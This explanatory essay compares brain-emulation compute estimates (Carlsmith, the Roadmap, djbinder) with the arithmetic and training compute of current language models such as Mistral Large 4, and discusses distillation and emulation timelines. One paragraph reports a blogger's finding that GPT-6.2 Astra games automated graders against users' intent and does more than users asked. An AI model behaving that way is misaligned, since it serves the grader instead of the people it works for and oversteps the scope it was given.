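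Carlsmith also points out that evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable parts, within tight limits on volume and energy, and could never start again with a new design. An engineer without these constraints might find a more efficient way to do the same tasks. But some people expect biology to be so efficient, or so badly suited to digital hardware, that a computer would need more arithmetic than his estimates allow. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more compelling, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computation is enough than to show that it is necessary.

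### From the retina to the whole brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early estimate of this kind. The retina, the layer of nervous tissue at the back of the eye, does the first stage of visual processing. Moravec assumed that its job was to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the brain.

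The retina does more than Moravec assumed. Carlsmith notes that it can also anticipate motion, adapt to different lighting and signal that an expected stimulus is missing. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells suggest a much higher figure, 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, although Carlsmith is very unsure of it. The retina also differs from the rest of the brain, for instance in being more specialised and less able to change with experience. Depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, the brain is between 10³ and 10⁶ times as large as the retina. The results for the whole brain are therefore far apart:

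- **From Moravec's estimate of the retina's function:** 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second.
- **From networks that predict the retina's cells:** 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Most of the disagreement arises because the modellers tried to reproduce different things. Moravec estimated the computation needed for a task, and probably left out part of the task. The networks reproduce the output of particular cells, which may involve a lot of arithmetic that the task does not require.

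An estimate based on the visual cortex is lower. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. By Carlsmith's estimate, the visual cortex has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so scaling up in proportion gives only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is surely too low, because the visual cortex does much more than sort photographs, and such networks still made mistakes that people do not.

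Carlsmith puts the most weight on an estimate that counts the brain's signals. He assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and neurons that spike between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach a synapse each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each of these gives

10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The same range includes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each neuron to "decide" whether to fire. Carlsmith expects that hormones, glial cells and other signalling mechanisms would add little computation, even if they are important, because they tend to be slower, less precise in space or less common than spikes. Learning is a larger uncertainty. The seven-layer network that Beniaguev, Segev and London fitted to a single simulated neuron implies a much higher figure, around 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

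From all this, Carlsmith concluded in 2020 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and he put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10 percent. He described these probabilities as subjective levels of confidence. He was forecasting what software could do, not when anyone would create it, and he warned that even if he was right, AI as capable as the brain might not arrive soon.

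A single chip can now perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the first number, and AI systems have taken over a good deal of skilled computer work. Neither development settles the forecast. A system that did everything a human brain can do on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would prove Carlsmith right, but the failure of every system so far does not prove him wrong, because the software might be at fault. His first judgement looks more plausible than it did in 2020, at least for tasks that involve text and code, because of what recent models can do with little computation.

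### The arithmetic in a current language model

Companies seldom publish the size of their strongest AI models, but the French company Mistral did so when it announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It uses only 49 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. Each parameter in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes

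2 × 49 × 10⁹ ≈ 10¹¹ FLOP

At an assumed 100 tokens a second, the model needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s.

The assumed speed is realistic. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured the previous version, Mistral Large 3, at between 69 and 138 tokens a second, depending on which company ran it. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which also uses 49 billion parameters per token, produces 78 tokens a second according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. Mistral's November 2026 documentation gives a slightly larger figure of 52 billion parameters per token for Large 4, but this barely changes the result.

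Sandberg and Bostrom's printed figure for a spiking network the size of a human brain, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, is 100,000 times as much as 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the corrected figure, 10¹⁹, is a million times as much. For a model that includes the concentrations of metabolites, at 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the ratio is a trillion. These ratios depend heavily on how efficiently the emulator works. With an event-driven simulation at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the ratio would be 1,000.

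The estimate for Mistral Large 4 leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens, so this could add a lot of computation for long documents. The estimate also leaves out the work of reading a document before responding. At 10¹¹ FLOP per token, reading 100,000 tokens takes 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Some systems run many copies of a model at once. In OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a lead agent proposes an approach to a hard problem and directs other agents to test alternatives in parallel, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). A hundred copies of a model like Large 4 would use about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

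The difference in memory is much smaller than the difference in arithmetic. A computer has to store all of Large 4's trillion parameters, although it uses only a twentieth at a time. At one or two bytes each, they take up 1 to 2 terabytes, about as much as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for simulating a mouse brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking model of a human brain needs 8,000 terabytes, roughly 4,000 to 8,000 times as much as Large 4.

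Comparing computation per second is also a little arbitrary, since a second of text is not equivalent to a second of thought. Comparing the total computation needed to finish a task avoids this problem. AI agents can use millions of tokens on a single programming task. At five million tokens, a task would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If an emulated programmer needed three hours for the same task, a spiking emulation at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would use about 10²² FLOP, or 20,000 times as much. The language model still uses far less computation, provided that it completes the task.

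### The computation that goes into training

Training a model takes far more computation than running it once, because training involves running it many times. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a lot of arithmetic for a language model. A single copy of Mistral Large 4 could run for 1.6 million years on it. For an emulator, it might be very little:

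| What the computer runs | FLOP/s | Multiple of Mistral Large 4 | Real-time running from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-functional model at Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 100 | 16,000 years |
| Event-driven spiking network | 10¹⁶ | 1,000 | 1,600 years |
| Spiking network, as the Roadmap prints it | 10¹⁸ | 100,000 | 16 years |
| Spiking network, from the Roadmap's factors | 10¹⁹ | 1 million | 19 months |
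| Compartment model | 10²² | 1 billion | 14 hours |
| Metabolites | 10²⁵ | 1 trillion | 50 seconds |

If a brain emulation had to include metabolite concentrations throughout the brain, and needed as much computation as the Roadmap estimates, the computation that went into one of the world's largest AI models would run it for less than a minute. The same amount of computation could run a spiking emulation for years.

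Grok 4's training run was already the largest known when the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), whether anyone would use 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2027. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest run in 2026 may well have been bigger than Grok 4's.

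The newer figures are less reliable. Infobae reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days, but gives no total in FLOP. If each GPU averaged 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the training took between 8 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, gives an informal guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Even that much computation would run a brain simulation at the metabolite level for only about two minutes.

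Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 GPUs, while Lu and colleagues used more than 14,000 for their human-scale brain simulation. Mistral's model can write software, whereas the simulation produced activity that resembled brain scans. According to Schons, the simulation ran at 1/120th of the speed of a living brain, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. Its creators extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution far too coarse to show single cells. The comparison is rough because the chips are of different generations and Mistral presumably used its own for much longer.

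Training computation alone doesn't determine how capable a model is. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people in the industry suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

### Whether the functions are the same

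The comparison matters only if the language model does what the brain does, and Carlsmith's standard is every cognitive task a human brain can perform. Mistral Large 4 falls well short of that, and so far as anyone has shown, so does every other AI system. Mistral Large 4 can still perform many of these tasks.

Mistral reports that a preview of Large 4 solved 93 percent of the 40 exercises in Cybench, which come from computer security competitions. The preview scored 28 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Three weeks later, Mistral released a version that had been trained further by trial and error. It scored 41 percent on Terminal-Bench and used 30 percent fewer output tokens. Each token took about the same amount of computation as before, so the same hardware could do considerably more. One cannot predict improvements like this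 from a count of FLOP/s.

Large 4 is also not the strongest model. In blind comparisons of programs written by the models, human graders preferred those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 78 percent of cases. The 10¹³ FLOP/s is therefore what one good model needs to run, and the best ones may need much more.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can operate a computer much as a person does. Infobae describes agents that use web browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs to produce complete documents and presentations, without needing a special interface for each program. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the later GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses the best human intelligence in some domains. Brown was describing his own company's product, but independent observers also found the model remarkably good at hard problems.

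They were less impressed by its reliability. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, published in November 2026, the AI blogger thezvi wrote that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also reported that it tends to do what an automated grader will reward, even when the user intended something else, and often does more than the user asked. Most of the feedback he collected was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make the models pleasant to work with.

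Benchmarks of finished work support this criticism to some extent. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. Large 4 scored only 19.7 percent, the highest in a comparison of models with publicly available weights. A human programmer who could win security competitions would presumably do better on routine changes, so the model's mix of skills is very different from a person's.

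AI systems also tend to need far more practice than people. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go, trained on 4.9 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. Schons says something similar about language models, which had to take in the whole internet before they became useful. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because evolution had already shaped the human brain before a person's first game, and a trained language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. But the model usually doesn't retain the task after the conversation ends, unless somebody stores the examples or trains it again.

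Physical skill is another large gap in the evidence, because every result above concerns work on a computer. Carlsmith's question covers cognitive tasks, and controlling a hand is at least partly a cognitive task. About four fifths of a human brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. A robot that could cook in an unfamiliar kitchen would be a much better test of whether other algorithms can replace what those neurons do.

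Because of these shortcomings, the ratios of 100,000 and a trillion compare a complete simulated brain with a system that has only some of a brain's abilities. The shortcomings don't show that AI needs as much computation as an emulation, since an unreliable model may need better training, and a robot may need better data or better hands. If the missing abilities needed 100 times as much arithmetic, Large 4's 10¹³ FLOP/s would become 10¹⁵, still a thousandth of the Roadmap's printed figure for a spiking network.

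### A particular person's memories

Better algorithms don't help someone who wants to copy a particular person. A language model can learn chemistry from textbooks because many people have written down the same chemistry. But a model trained on someone's diary cannot learn a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, so a copy has to get that memory from the brain itself.

The amount of information may be very large. The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (djbinder, 2026) assumes 170 trillion synapses and about 100 bits to describe each one. That comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 2,000 terabytes, roughly 1,000 times the size of Large 4's parameters at two bytes each. A person's memories probably do not depend on all of those bits, but nobody knows which ones to leave out.

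In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the term "mortal computation". Ordinary digital chips all perform the same arithmetic, so engineers can save a network's parameters and load them onto another chip if the first one fails. In that sense, the network's knowledge is immortal. Hinton considered giving this up by letting a network learn to use the analogue quirks of one particular piece of hardware, which might make the hardware much cheaper to build and run. The network's parameters would then be useless on any other piece, and its knowledge would be lost when the hardware broke.

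A mortal computer has no program that anyone could copy, and EuanMcLean and Chirimuuta suspect the same is true of the brain. Hinton proposed that its knowledge could still be preserved through distillation, in which a new system, the student, trains on the outputs of an old one, the teacher. The student learns to match both the teacher's answers and the probabilities the teacher assigns to wrong answers.

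Suppose the teacher sorts pictures into 1,024 categories. Labelling a picture "wolf" conveys at most 10 bits. The teacher's full output for that picture has 1,023 independent probabilities, which might show that a husky was also plausible, a fox less so, and a teapot ruled out. From enough of these outputs, the student can learn how the teacher generalises, even if it runs on entirely different hardware and never sees the teacher's parameters.

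Knowledge can therefore survive even when the program can't be separated from the hardware and the hardware isn't copied. People do something similar when they teach. A language model trained on human writing has also learned from the outputs of many brains, although a text contains only the words the writer chose, not the probabilities of the alternatives.

In distillation, a student can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal, and human brains output very little information. Speech carries roughly 40 bits a second. Thirty years of nonstop talking would transmit about 4 × 10¹⁰ bits, less than 1/400,000 of djbinder's estimate for the synapses, and most of what people say is predictable or repeated. Distillation from speech and writing therefore has the same limits as training on a diary.

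Direct recordings of brain activity would provide richer data, but they capture only what the brain does during the recording. A finished emulation would be a much better source, because researchers could question it for as long as they liked and record every simulated neuron. They might then train a smaller network to behave like the emulated person with a fraction of the computation, but they would have to build and run the emulation first.

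### Whether emulation could arrive in time

Some people hope that emulations could make the development of advanced AI safer, for instance by letting trusted people work as software, at high speed and in many copies. djbinder doubts that emulation will arrive in time for this or be affordable if it does. His memo is a set of rough calculations and relies heavily on Zanichelli and colleagues' report. He says he used the AI model Claude extensively for the calculations.

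He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most human intellectual work, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. For the first human emulation, he quotes Schons, who would guess the late 2040s if researchers first succeed with a small animal, but says this could easily be 20 to 50 years too early. That emulation would probably be a generic brain that could not form new long-term memories, making it much less useful than a trusted colleague.

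AGI could speed up the work, but some steps involve living tissue and take a certain time however clever the researchers are. Djbinder's schedule after AGI has three stages, which have to happen largely one after another:

1. **Finding the rules by which neurons respond and change: 3 to 12 months.** Each batch of laboratory neurons needs one to three months to mature.
2. **Testing the method on a mouse: 2 to 4 months.** Researchers would have to scan at least one mouse brain, simulate it and compare its behaviour with a living mouse's.
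3. **Scanning a human brain: 2 to 4 months.** Preparing the tissue alone takes several weeks.

Added together, these come to between 7 and 20 months. Djbinder thinks several years after AGI is more plausible than several months.

He worries most about the rules for slow change. How a neuron responds from one second to the next seems fairly robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. Learning over hours and days is more sensitive to molecular detail. Common antidepressants change how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore behave like a person on a long course of some unknown drug. This may be acceptable to researchers who want typical brain activity, but not to anyone who wants to rely on a particular person's judgement.

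Djbinder estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at most about five times as fast as a living brain. Schons estimates 20,000 GPUs for a human brain made of the simplest model neurons. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for its language model Large 4, so an hour of text at 100 tokens a second, or 360,000 tokens, costs about 76 cents. An hour of emulation would therefore cost at least 26,000 times as much as an hour of text from the model.

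Chips will get cheaper for both emulation and AI, so emulation would become more competitive with AI only if its own methods improved faster, for instance through distillation. djbinder expects even distilled emulations to remain uncompetitive at intellectual work. That seems right for any job that AI can do, but it does not apply when the customer wants a specific person, because no cheaper product is then a substitute.

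The conclusion about timing is less certain than the one about computation because it depends on forecasts of both AGI and emulation. It would also change if governments agreed to halt AI development for long enough. Djbinder accepts that emulation could be valuable in that case, but considers the combination unlikely.

### Using emulation costs in AI forecasts

Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast advanced AI partly by estimating when an affordable computer would match the brain. But suitable hardware does not supply the software. Both recognised this and made separate arguments about software, so their dates depend on those arguments as well as on the hardware.

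The computation needed for emulation can still set an upper limit on what a person's abilities require. If someone showed that a spiking emulation on 10¹⁹ FLOP/s reproduced everything a person can do, nobody could claim that the same abilities require 10²² FLOP/s. It does not set a lower limit, because an AI system might do the same work on 10¹³ FLOP/s even if an emulation turned out to need 10²⁵. A forecaster who waited for computers to reach the emulation figure could be many years late.

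Estimates for task-functional models are more useful, because they can help to predict the cost of training. Carlsmith explains that this was why his employer wanted the study, and that his colleague Ajeya Cotra was using his figures for such a forecast. A simple version shows how the method works. Suppose a model needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and has to learn from as much experience as a person of about 30 has had, or 10⁹ seconds. Running it for that long takes

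10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Grok 4 used 500 times as much computation, and it did not have all of a 30-year-old's abilities. Either Carlsmith's central figure is too low, or current training methods need much more experience than a person does, or the data lacked something important. We can't tell from the amount of computation which explanation is right. With 10²¹ FLOP/s, at the top of Carlsmith's likely range, the same calculation gives 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times what Grok 4 used, so this method doesn't narrow down a date very much.

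The computation required also changes as algorithms improve. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He infers that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length before they answer. He also quotes an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, writing in a personal capacity that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of computation.

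Brain emulation might eventually contribute to this progress by revealing how brains do things that AI does badly. Schons regards emulations mainly as scientific instruments for studying solutions found in nature, so that engineers can use them elsewhere. Emulating a human brain may be unnecessary for that purpose. If an emulated fly showed how a small brain learns from a handful of examples, AI developers could use the method without simulating any neurons.
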